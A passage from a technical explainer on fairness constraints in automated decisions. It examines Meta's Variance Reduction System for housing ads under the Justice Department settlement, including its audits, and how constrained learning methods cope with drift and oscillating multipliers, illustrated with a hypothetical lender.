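With two groups, a perfectly trained network would give each user a score of twice the probability of being a woman, minus one. A user with an 80% probability would score 0.6, and the controller would raise the bid. The network learns to estimate gender from behaviour without being given any individual's gender, and the same holds for race. This is a milder form of the legal problem in section 3, where the lender changes individual decisions to correct a gap between groups, though here the Justice Department negotiated the arrangement and a court approved it.

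### Steering by a target

The VRS steers each advertisement towards a target rather than solving a CMDP with multipliers. Its reward contains no revenue, so the controllers have nothing to maximise subject to a limit. Meta calls the factor on the bid a "VRS multiplier", but unlike the multipliers in section 4, it never changes in response to a violation. Timmaraju and colleagues point out that the controllers' choices do not affect which user comes next. The best choice is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, and the problem is more like a series of separate decisions than long-term planning.

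The controllers receive only the sign of the variance, so they respond to a shortfall of 1 percentage point exactly as they do to one of 20. They also keep correcting advertisements that are already within 10%. This provides a safety margin against noisy measurements, but it may reduce performance considerably, because removing the last part of a gap can reduce performance the most (section 4).

If too many advertisements exceeded 10%, the system would not automatically strengthen its corrections. Meta's staff would have to change the factors or retrain the controllers. They and the reviewer serve the same function as a multiplier in a CMDP, but over months.

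### Meta's own trials

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and in a two-week trial on Meta's live system. They classed an advertisement as "non-conforming" if it had at least 300 impressions and a variance above 10%, and compared the share of such advertisements with the share in a control group.

| Version | Setting | Fall in non-conforming ads, gender | Fall in non-conforming ads, race |
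|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only | Simulation | 84% | 51% |
| Raise only | Live | 54% | 30% |
| Raise and lower | Simulation | 92% | 68% |
| Raise and lower | Live | 76% | 54% |

They attribute the weaker live results to the extra infrastructure a live service needs and to differences between the simulated auctions and real ones. A lender that tests a policy only in simulation should expect weaker results in live use too. The improvement also took about two weeks to level off, which is longer than many campaigns last.

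These are relative reductions, so whether they are large enough depends on the starting point. For race, the settlement's final limit allowed at most 19% of larger advertisements to be non-conforming. A 54% reduction meets that limit only if the share was at most about 41% beforehand. The trials measured variance and don't show how many people saw the advertisements or what advertisers paid.

### The targets and the reviewer

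The settlement sets a minimum for *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within 5% or 10%, rather than limiting the variance of every advertisement. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three stages. The table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the coverage for two later periods.

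| Requirement | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Measured, Sept–Dec 2023 | Measured, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

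Slightly lower targets applied to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The narrowest margin was for estimated race in late 2023, when 81.3% of these advertisements were within 10% and the target was 80.1%.

A coverage target is not one of the four kinds of promise in section 5. It allows a fixed share of advertisements to violate the limit by any amount, so an advertisement with a variance of 60% counts the same as one with 11%.

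The consulting firm Guidehouse verified the figures every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. If Meta missed its targets once, it had to explain the cause and the remedy. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure, which required at least 60 days of talks before the judge became involved. Guidehouse's reports came out about two months after each period ended, so a shortfall could have lasted about a year before reaching the judge this way.

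The measured coverage for late 2023 comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 1, 2024). Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly Meta's figures, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. The firm could not see individual records, but it did build an artificial data set to test the steps that produced the totals. The verification therefore went further than the recalculation that Imana and colleagues describe.

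Those tests led Meta to discover a fault. To estimate the eligible ratio, Meta requested a sample of 6,000 users per advertisement, and an alert was supposed to go off if more than 1% of samples contained less than three quarters of that number. In late 2023, about 10% fell that short. Guidehouse considered 385 users enough, because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and over 99.7% of samples were at least that large. A margin of 5 points is a weak standard when one of the limits is itself 5%, and a sample of 6,000 would give a margin of about 1.3 points. Guidehouse also estimated how much the smallest samples could have inflated coverage, and found that Meta would have met every target anyway.

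Estimating race raises a harder problem, because assigning people to the likelier group can make a gap look smaller than it is (section 6). Variance in actual race may therefore exceed the variance that Meta reports. In *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 30, 2024), Guidehouse notes that coverage is sensitive to the probability threshold Meta uses to assign people to racial groups, and accepts Meta's choice of 50% as standard practice. The figures also omit some impressions, such as those to people in postcodes with too few residents for BISG. Another Guidehouse report notes that its totals exclude some housing advertisements that advertisers had placed in more than one special category.

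### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they bought advertisements. They ran each one twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta may reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label, so their six advertisements were for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each for race and for gender on three audiences, which makes 36 pairs of labelled and unlabelled runs. Every advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

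The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Each contained 7,500 Black men, 7,500 Black women, 7,500 white men and 7,500 white women. Because Meta tells advertisers the location of the people they reach but not their race, the auditors arranged the audiences so that location revealed race.

In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the VRS brought it below 5%. There was less variance by gender to correct, since 15 of the 18 advertisements in that half of the experiment were within 5% even without the VRS.

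Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratio, so the auditors estimated it from the average delivery ratio of the advertisements with the VRS switched on, which was 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. This is partly circular, because advertisements will tend to be close to their own average whether or not that average is the right target. But the main result doesn't depend much on the estimate. The hair advertisement went to about 43–44% Black users with the VRS and 60–65% without it, so if the true eligible ratio was 50%, the advertisement's variance still fell from 10–15% to 6–7%.

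The VRS had far less effect on employment and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a post by Meta's deputy general counsel, announced the extension in October 2023. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as credit or employment, 55–60% of the users it reached were Black, which was closer to the result without the VRS than to the result for housing. Meta has no court-ordered targets for employment or credit. The comparison covers one advertisement on three audiences, so it may not hold for others, but it suggests that the legal target made a difference.

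### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, switching on the VRS reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching fewer people on a fixed budget means a higher cost per person. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without the VRS and 902 with it, the cost per 1,000 rises from $20 to about $22. Meta doesn't tell advertisers when the VRS has changed a bid or how much the change cost them.

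The two advertisements in a pair went to different audiences so they would not bid against each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers may therefore explain some of the gap in any single pair. The budgets were also tiny, and a $20,000 campaign might produce different results.

A lower total lets the system reduce variance by *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose an advertisement reaches 1,200 women and 800 men, and the eligible ratio is 50% for each. If the system changes this to 780 women and 750 men, and each person sees the advertisement once, the variance falls from 10% to 1%, but fewer women and fewer men see it. The settlement allows this, just as the limit on the gap allows the lender to cut loans in branch A.

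Imana and colleagues examined the hair advertisement for levelling down. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw it less often with the VRS. In a fifth, one group saw it much less often, without a corresponding increase for the other. They later corrected an error in the figures for men, but their conclusions did not change. The hair advertisement is an extreme case, chosen because its audience was likely to be skewed, and missing it does not affect anyone's access to housing. The settlement could have prevented levelling down by also requiring that the VRS not reduce an advertisement's total impressions. The auditors recommend something similar.

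### Impressions, people and large campaigns

Because the settlement counts impressions, an advertisement can meet its target by being shown to the same few people repeatedly. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. With an eligible ratio of 50%, its variance is zero. They recommend counting the people reached instead. This seems right, because someone probably benefits little more from seeing a landlord's advertisement a hundred times than from seeing it a few times.

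The coverage target also gives an advertisement with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. To show how much this could matter, the auditors analysed nearly 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. A coverage target of 81% lets 19% of advertisements exceed the limit. If those were the largest advertisements, 79% of all impressions would escape correction, compared with 19% if they were chosen at random. At the 5% threshold, 39% of advertisements may exceed the limit, and if those were the largest, 90% of impressions would escape correction.

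This calculation shows what the settlement permits. The auditors do not show that Meta left out large campaigns. They used political advertisements because Meta publishes data on their spending and impressions. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against such an omission. In mid-2024, 85.5% of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% for estimated race, compared with 83.8% of all those with at least 300, so the smaller advertisements did worse, as one would expect from noisier measurements. But these figures do not show how advertisements with a million impressions did. The simplest way to find out would be to report coverage separately for several sizes of campaign, as the auditors suggest.

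Ebadolahi adds that the system covers only race and gender, and treats them separately. An advertisement could therefore meet both targets while reaching hardly any Black women, which is the problem of groups within groups from section 2.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split each $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons, this nearly always reached more people than the VRS in every group they measured, at a lower cost per person. They conclude that the extra cost comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. Advertisers can also understand an equal budget split far more easily than a neural network's bid adjustments.

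The auditors acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $12.50 for women, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for men and 800 for women, and the variance against an even baseline is 5.6%. Meta could correct this by moving money between the groups as results came in.

A larger obstacle is that the auditors knew everyone's race and gender from voter records. Most advertisers don't, and Meta forbids them to target housing advertisements by gender. The auditors propose that Meta split the audience itself, using estimated characteristics. Meta would then have to sort individuals into racial groups before showing them anything, whereas the VRS uses estimated race only in totals. It would also set explicit budgets by race, which looks more like disparate treatment than adjusting bids based on a behavioural summary does.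 The experiment shows that a cheaper method exists, but a court might not accept it.

Meta has defended the system by pointing to its verified compliance with the targets, and is not known to have replied publicly to the audit. The auditors agree that the VRS met the settlement's measure for housing, but their main criticisms are of the measure itself, so compliance doesn't address them.

### After June 27, 2026

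The injunction bound Meta only until the settlement ended on June 27, 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the parties had extended the settlement, and neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced whether the VRS is still running. Meta's 2023 post has no notice that the system has stopped, but this is weak evidence because Meta had not updated the post since December 2023.

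The public record of the system's performance ends almost two years before the supervision did. The U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering May to August 2024. The department last updated that page in January 2025.

Meta still restricted the targeting of housing ads shortly before the term ended. *Special Ad Categories*, its guide for software developers, updated on May 21, 2026, bars housing advertisers from selecting people by gender or postcode and requires a radius of at least 15 miles around any place they select in the United States. The guide covers what advertisers may select and does not mention the VRS.

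The settlement has ended and no longer requires Meta to run the system and meet its targets, but the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company. The Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same allegations expired with the settlement. The federal government seems unlikely to bring a new disparate impact suit given the policy changes in section 3, but private plaintiffs still can.

Outsiders could check whether the VRS still works for housing by repeating part of the 2025 audit. Running the hair advertisement three times with the housing label and three times without it would cost $120 at the auditors' budgets. If both versions reach audiences that are 60–65% Black, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

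## When the population or the data change

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections assume that future applicants will resemble past ones. *Drift* breaks this assumption and can arise in three ways. The world may change by itself, as when a factory near branch B closes and incomes fall. The training model may have been wrong all along, so the change appears on the day of release, as when Meta's VRS worked less well in live use than in simulation (section 7). Or the system's own decisions may change the people it decides about, because repaying a loan builds up a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it.

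All three causes can look the same in the lender's books, for instance as a fall in repayment in B. Timing helps to tell them apart. A wrong model produces errors from the first month. If the local economy caused the fall, other lenders in the area should see it too. If the lender caused it, it should come roughly one loan term after a change in the lender's own approvals. The cause matters because re-estimating and carrying on is a sensible response to a factory closure, but not to a problem that the lender's next decision will create again.

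### A multiplier that lags

Suppose the lender has settled at the solution from section 4, with a multiplier λ of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1. Business in B then worsens, and monthly profit there becomes 0.4*b* − *b*². The most profitable rate in B without the rule falls from 0.4 to 0.2. For a given λ, the lender now chooses *b* = 0.2 + λ/2, and the gap is 0.4 − λ. With a step size of 0.5, the next four months look like this.

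| Month after the change | λ | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 0.463 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.362 |

The right multiplier is now 0.3, which gives rates of 0.45 and 0.35 and a profit of 0.355. Every month until the multiplier reaches 0.3, the lender breaks the limit and earns more than 0.355, so it profits from the delay.

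Each month λ rises by the step size times the excess over the limit, so the total excess can be predicted by dividing the total rise in λ by the step size, which here gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A step size of 1 would have confined the violation to the first month, but large steps also amplify noise and can make the weights oscillate even when the population and data are stable.

If B's business keeps getting worse, the multiplier λ never catches up. Suppose the gap the lender would choose without a rule grows by 0.01 every month. λ then has to rise by 0.01 a month to keep pace. With a step size of 0.5, it rises that fast only while the gap is 0.02 above the limit, so the gap stays at 0.12 for as long as the decline lasts.

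A lender that had frozen its approval rates at 0.55 and 0.45 would never have broken the rule. It would have lost money in B and earned 0.335 in total, about 6% less than the best permitted pair. Adjusting the rates was therefore riskier than freezing them, because the rule limited rates that the lender set itself. Freezing the cut-off scores would not have given the same protection, because B's approval rate falls if its applicants' scores do. The lender could also have re-estimated B's profit formula and computed the multiplier of 0.3 directly, but only if it had updated its beliefs about B as B changed.

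### A belief that lags

Suppose the lender's belief about repayment is Beta(8000, 2000), which has the weight of 10,000 past loans and a mean of 0.80. Conditions change, and borrowers repay only 600 of the next 1,000 loans. Bayes' rule gives Beta(8600, 2400), with a mean of 0.78. Its 95% range, about 0.774 to 0.790, is far too narrow and excludes the recent repayment rate of 0.60. The arithmetic is correct, but the model assumes one unchanging repayment rate for all 11,000 loans.

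A common remedy is *forgetting*, which shrinks the old counts before adding new ones. If the lender first cuts the old counts to a tenth, it starts from Beta(800, 200), and the same 1,000 loans move the mean to 0.70. Forgetting also makes the lender's belief noisier. The table shows the trade-off if the lender repeats the cut before every batch of 1,000 loans and the true rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

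| Share of old counts kept | New loans until the error is below 0.02 | Evidence held in the long run | 95% margin in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,111 loans | ±0.029 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 2,000 loans | ±0.021 |
| 90% | 22,000 | 10,000 loans | ±0.010 |
| 100% | 90,000 | grows without limit | shrinks towards zero |

This trade-off is worst for a small branch. With 50 applicants a month and an approval rate of 45%, branch B needs almost four years to make 1,000 loans. If the lender forgets old data quickly, its estimate for B will always have a wide margin, and a cautious lender refuses people whose estimates have wide margins (section 6).

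Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, apply forgetting to a whole CMDP. Their algorithm throws away its estimates of reward and cost at regular intervals and keeps only the multiplier. The interval depends on a *variation budget* B, which adds up the changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from each episode to the next. Over K episodes, the program restarts after every

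$$\frac{K^{0.6}}{B^{2/3}} \text{ episodes.}$$

With K = 1,000, the interval is 63 episodes if B is 1 and 16 if B is 8. Regret grows like $B^{1/3}K^{4/5}$ when the designers know B in advance, and like $B^{1/3}K^{8/9}$ when they don't.

Wei and colleagues also prove that total violation is zero once the number of episodes, K, is large enough, but no lender could run that many. With ten states, two actions, twelve steps per episode and a policy that exceeds the requirement by 1, the theorem requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. The total also counts any margin above the requirement as negative violation, so episodes that exceed the requirement can offset those that fall short.

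### What no algorithm can promise

In the worst case, the world changes as if an opponent had chosen every change to make the lender fail. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) studied this case in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*. They proved that, in general, no algorithm can meet its constraints on average and also earn as much reward as it could have earned within them had it known every change in advance.

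In a two-year example, a lender can use a safe setting or a bold one. The safe setting earns nothing extra and keeps the gap exactly at the limit. The bold setting earns 1 extra each month, but in the first year it puts the gap 0.1 above the limit. In the second year, the bold setting either puts the gap 0.1 below the limit or leaves it 0.1 above, and nobody can tell in advance which.

Suppose the lender uses the bold setting in *m* of the first twelve months. If the gap later drops, the best policy in hindsight was to be bold for all 24 months, which meets the limit on average and earns 24, so the lender's regret is at least 12 − *m*. If the gap does not drop, the lender has a total violation of at least 0.1*m*, which nothing it does in the second year can reduce. With *m* = 6, it risks either a regret of 6 or a violation of 0.6. Over a period ten times as long, both figures are ten times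 as large, so no choice of *m* keeps both small.

The impossibility result depends on a lenient benchmark, since the hindsight policy may exceed the limit for a year and compensate later. A legal duty that applies every month would rule that policy out. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) avoid the impossibility by comparing the learner only with policies that meet the budget over every window of K rounds. A six-month window would exclude the policy that exceeds the limit for a year. Mannor and colleagues also identify a lower target that a learner can always reach, the convex hull of the hindsight reward, which is roughly that reward with its upward bulges flattened. With a single constraint, nothing higher is attainable.

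### Guarantees that weaken as the world changes more

Real markets change, but rarely in the most damaging way possible. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, therefore let the guarantee depend on how much change there is. Over T episodes, their bounds on regret and on violation both grow like

$$\sqrt{T} + C,$$

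leaving out constants and logarithms. Months below the limit earn no credit here. C measures how far the world strays from one fixed, imaginary world, chosen to make the total distance as small as possible. For a single cost, with average value $\bar g_t$ in episode t, this is

$$C = \min_{g} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar g_t - g \rVert_1 .$$

Stradi and colleagues calculate the same quantity for the reward and use the larger of the two. If the environment is stable, C is zero and only the usual √T term remains. In the worst case, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes vacuous, as the impossibility result implies.

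C and Wei and colleagues' variation budget measure different things. The table compares them for a single cost that changes by 0.2 at some point in 100 months. For comparison, √100 is 10.

| Pattern of change | C | Variation budget |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbance of five months, then back to normal | 1 | 0.4 |
| One permanent change halfway through | 10 | 0.2 |
| A switch back and forth every month | 10 | 19.8 |

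A factory closure is a permanent change that barely affects the variation budget but makes C grow until the new conditions have lasted as long as the old ones. If the closure comes after ten stable years, the bound of Stradi and colleagues therefore allows violations to keep adding up for another ten. The bound of Wei and colleagues handles the closure well but lets good months cancel bad ones. A lender whose duty applies every month would want a bound that handles permanent changes well without allowing this cancellation.

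The method of Stradi and colleagues has a further drawback for legal duties. To cope with change, it widens its margins of error by an amount that depends on C, then uses optimistic estimates of both the reward and the constraint for unfamiliar policies. The method of Satija and colleagues in section 5 instead ruled out policies whose fairness was in doubt. If C is unknown, a supervising program runs several copies of the method, each with a different assumed value of C, and learns which to follow.

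The latest results concern *bandits*, which are repeated choices among a few options without any states. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, criticises forgetting on a schedule because the designers have to fix the schedule before they know how irregular the changes will be. The alternative there is a multiplier, updated after every round much as in section 4, combined with a learning rule suited to seeing only the result of the chosen option. If V is the total change in the rewards and P is how far the best mix of options moves in total, the method achieves

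$$\text{regret} \approx \min\big(\sqrt{PT},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big), \qquad \text{violation} \approx \sqrt{T}.$$

In general, no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly. With V = 1 and 1,000 rounds, these formulas bound regret at about 100 and violation at about 32, while an earlier method's bound is 178 for each. If P and V are not known in advance, the regret bound rises to about 215 and the violation bound stays the same.

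This does not contradict Mannor and colleagues, because Si Salem compares the learner with policies that respect the limit in every round and assumes that one fixed mix of options always satisfies it by some margin. The lender meets this assumption, since equal approval rates give a gap of zero whatever happens to the economy. A limit on default rates might not, because after a bad enough recession no lending policy would satisfy it. The violation is a signed total here too.

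### Preparing for a wrong model

The lender can plan for drift instead of reacting to it. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) replaces the single training model with a set of plausible ones. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy the constraint under every model in the set. One such set contains every model that follows the training model except for a fixed fraction of the time, when anything may happen.

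The lender can see what this costs. Suppose it fixes cut-off scores for a year in which falling incomes may lower B's approval rate at a given cut-off. The gap must stay between −0.1 and 0.1 all year. The profits in the table are for the original formulas, with no fall in B's approval rate.

| Largest fall in B's rate to prepare for | Gap to plan for | Monthly profit if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
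| 0 | 0.1 | 0.515 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| 0.3 | none works | – |

Preparing for a fall of 0.2 costs about 8% of profit every month, whether or not the fall comes. No policy is feasible for a fall of 0.3, so a lender that tries to be safe against everything ends up without one.

Robustness also makes the computation harder. The worst model for profit may differ from the worst model for the constraint, and subtracting a weighted cost from each step's reward no longer gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The duality gap may return (section 4). Wang and colleagues prove only that their multiplier method reaches a point where the constraint holds and small changes bring no improvement.

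The method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) updates the policy in two steps, without multipliers. It finds a better policy near the current one under the worst model for reward, then projects it onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint under the worst model for cost. In a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake, it satisfied the constraint, while a similar method that relied on the training model violated it. In a third test, both methods satisfied the constraint. The theoretical limit on violation at each update is loose because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a thousand when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a million when it is 0.99.

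Sometimes only the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants in A. In B, it approves 50% of those with a credit history and 25% of those without. If a fifth of B's applicants have no history, B's overall rate is 45% and the gap is 0.05. If that share rises to three fifths, B's rate drops to 35% and the gap becomes 0.15, although the lender treats each kind of applicant as before.

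Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, call a change in the population *demographic shift* and point out that it often invalidates earlier fairness guarantees. They developed Shifty, a family of algorithms whose high-confidence guarantees still hold after such a shift. They report that, on records of university entrance exams and students' later success, the version based on Student's t-test avoided unfair bias after the shift, while existing methods did not.

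This protection again makes the lender more cautious. If the share of applicants without a credit history might reach two fifths, the lender has to judge its policy as if it already had. The gap is then exactly 0.10, which leaves no room for sampling error, so the policy would fail a test that it passes easily today. The protection also covers only changes in the mix of applicants. If people without a credit history start to apply with lower incomes than before, reweighting the old records won't reveal it.

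### When lending changes the borrowers

A fairness rule can itself start the drift. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (a different Liu from the one behind the survey in section 6), asked what happens to a group's average credit score after one round of lending. Repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it. If a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change from a loan is

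$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big),$$

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. People who get no loan keep their scores on average. Plotted against the approval rate, the group's average change first rises, as the safest borrowers gain, then peaks, falls, and may drop below zero. Liu and colleagues call this the *outcome curve*.

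"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" assumes that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected credit score, since a default costs the bank the whole sum and repayment earns it only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A bank that must approve both groups at the same rate can lower a group's average score by lending to people who will probably default. The danger is greatest when the protected group is small, because the common rate is then close to the one that suits the majority.

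The lender's branch B illustrates this after its business has worsened. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 60. The lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.6, and the marginal applicant at approval rate *b* repays with probability 0.8 − *b*, which matches B's new profit formula. The average score change across all of B's applicants is then 28*b* − 55*b*² points.

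| Rule | Rate in B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None, highest profit | 0.20 | +3.4 |
| Gap of at most 0.1 | 0.35 | +3.1 |
| Equal rates, branches of equal size | 0.40 | +2.4 |
| Equal rates, A far larger than B | close to 0.60 | about −3.0 |

Before the business worsened, the same limit of 0.1 had helped B slightly by raising its rate from 0.40 to 0.45 and its average change from +11.2 to +11.4. A limit that benefits a group can therefore start to harm it when the economy changes, even if the rule stays the same. The best rate for B's scores is now about 0.25, which would cost the lender only 0.0025 a month. But with A at 0.6, the gap would be 0.35, far over the limit.

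Equal opportunity, which compares only people who would repay, isn't reliably safer. Liu and colleagues show that it can also cause a decline, and that it sometimes makes the bank lend less to the protected group than it would if it only maximized profit. Their results are more favourable to fairness rules when the bank underestimates how well the group repays, because the bank then lends too little to begin with and a rule that raises the rate has more room to help. In practice, a lender with few past loans in B may well be making this error.

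Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead makes the delayed effect a constraint. Its method, ELF, requires each measure of later harm to stay at or below zero, and users can also add the kind of fairness test that RobinHood applies. Both approaches need good evidence about how loans affect people later, which few lenders collect.

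Later work found conditions in which fairness and profit stop conflicting. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) let a lender choose among policies with different fairness weights, then tested each policy on the population it had produced. Lending to an applicant exactly at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If she repays, her chance of repaying again might rise from 0.60 to 0.65, and her next loan would then earn 0.10 on the profit scale above. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time. Accepting her is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 in the next round, while refusing her leaves her at the break-even point. Where this holds and fairness means helping the worse-off group, every sufficiently small fairness weight is a mistake, because some larger weight is at least as good for both profit and fairness and better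 for one of them.

If fairness means closing the gap, the lender may also cut loans to the better-off group, and the gain on one group must outweigh the loss on the other. On US credit-score data from the Federal Reserve, small fairness weights were again worse than larger ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' work, since a small step past the break-even point can help everyone while a large one pushes people into default. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that scores itself on accuracy can appear to improve because its borrowers defaulted and became easier to classify.

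### Learning how people respond

These calculations assume that the lender knows how a loan affects a borrower. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023), the program learns this during deployment. The state in their CMDP is the whole population, described by people's features, groups and qualifications, and the action is a cut-off score for each group. The program maximises its total reward over an episode subject to a limit on total disparity.

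L-UCBFair uses a multiplier and optimistic estimates, and over K episodes its regret and total excess disparity both grow like √K. The proof assumes that everything depends linearly on a list of features. With ten features and episodes of 150 steps, the bound is uninformative until about 22 million episodes, even ignoring its constants. A companion program, R-TD3, has no such guarantee. It gives disparity a weight that rises from almost 0 to 1 during each episode, so it tolerates early unfairness to reach a better end state.

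Yin and colleagues tested L-UCBFair and R-TD3 on simulated populations, some fitted to a standard data set on income, in which people gradually adopt whichever behaviour benefits them more. Two comparison programs optimised each step separately, with equal weight on loss and disparity. One produced a growing disparity of up to 0.073 on the paper's measure. The other, which focused on the group with the higher loss, kept it to about 0.005. Both comparison programs still drove the groups' qualification rates apart. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 brought both groups to high qualification rates and earned more reward in the long run.

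The reward in these tests was the share of people who were both qualified and approved, with no penalty for bad loans, so it is a poor measure of a lender's profit. In the purely synthetic population, Yin and colleagues also assumed that easy approval makes people less qualified later. The program learned to approve fewer people at first, which raised qualification rates and later increased the reward, but disadvantaged the people it turned away early on.

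Tang, Ho and Liu (2020) motivate *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* with the opposite effect, in which frequent refusals damage a group's ability to repay. Standard methods, including the Thompson sampling of section 6, then have regret that grows in proportion to time, because the results they learn from partly reflect their own earlier choices. The remedy is to hold each choice fixed until the influence of earlier ones has faded, and then measure its results. This reduces regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, the best possible. The wait is impractical for a small lender. If the influence of past decisions shrinks by 10% a month, it takes 44 months to fall below 1%, so testing ten combinations of approval rates would take about 37 years.

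Whichever way the effect runs, a constraint that only equalises groups allows levelling down (section 7). Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, identify this flaw in the methods of Wen and colleagues and of Satija and colleagues. Blandin and Kash instead add separate rewards for the lender's profit, the groups' qualifications and equality between the groups, so that harming a group lowers the score. Certain weights guarantee that the disadvantaged group, the advantaged group or both end up no worse off than if the lender pursued only profit. However, the weights are fixed and don't enforce a stated limit on the gap between groups.

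Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could validate such methods, and that this may raise ethical problems. A lender can learn something without experimenting by comparing applicants who scored just above an old cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups differ little except that the first got loans, so their credit records a few years later would show whether the loans had helped. The comparison covers only people near that cut-off, but they are also the people affected when the lender moves it slightly.

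## Oscillating weights and contradictory requirements

Larger steps help a multiplier adjust faster when the market changes (section 8), but steps that are too large make it oscillate even in a stable market. Multipliers can also keep moving because no policy satisfies all the requirements, so they have no stable values to converge to. An engineer can fix oscillations caused by step size with better settings, but when requirements contradict each other, someone has to decide which one to relax. Otherwise, the program's settings determine the outcome by accident.

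### Steps that overshoot

In the lender's original problem, the right multiplier is 0.1, and each monthly update multiplies the difference from 0.1 by 1 − η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the difference halves each month. With η = 1.8, the factor is −0.8, so the multiplier lands on the other side of 0.1 each time, slightly closer. With η = 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so the multiplier also switches sides but moves further away until it hits zero, its lowest permitted value.

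| Month | λ, step size 1.8 | Gap | λ, step size 2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.250 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.049 | 0.250 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.200 |

With a step size of 1.8, the gap doesn't settle within 0.01 of the limit until month 12, compared with month 5 for a step size of 0.5. With a step size of 2.5, the lender alternates forever between two pairs of rates, 0.6 and 0.4 in one month and 0.475 and 0.525 in the next. The gap averages 0.075, so the lender meets a yearly limit but not a monthly one (section 5). It earns an average of 0.504 a month, less than the 0.515 it would earn with the best permitted pair. It would also approve an applicant in A whose score falls between the two cut-offs in March and refuse her in April, for reasons unrelated to her.

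### Policies that respond slowly

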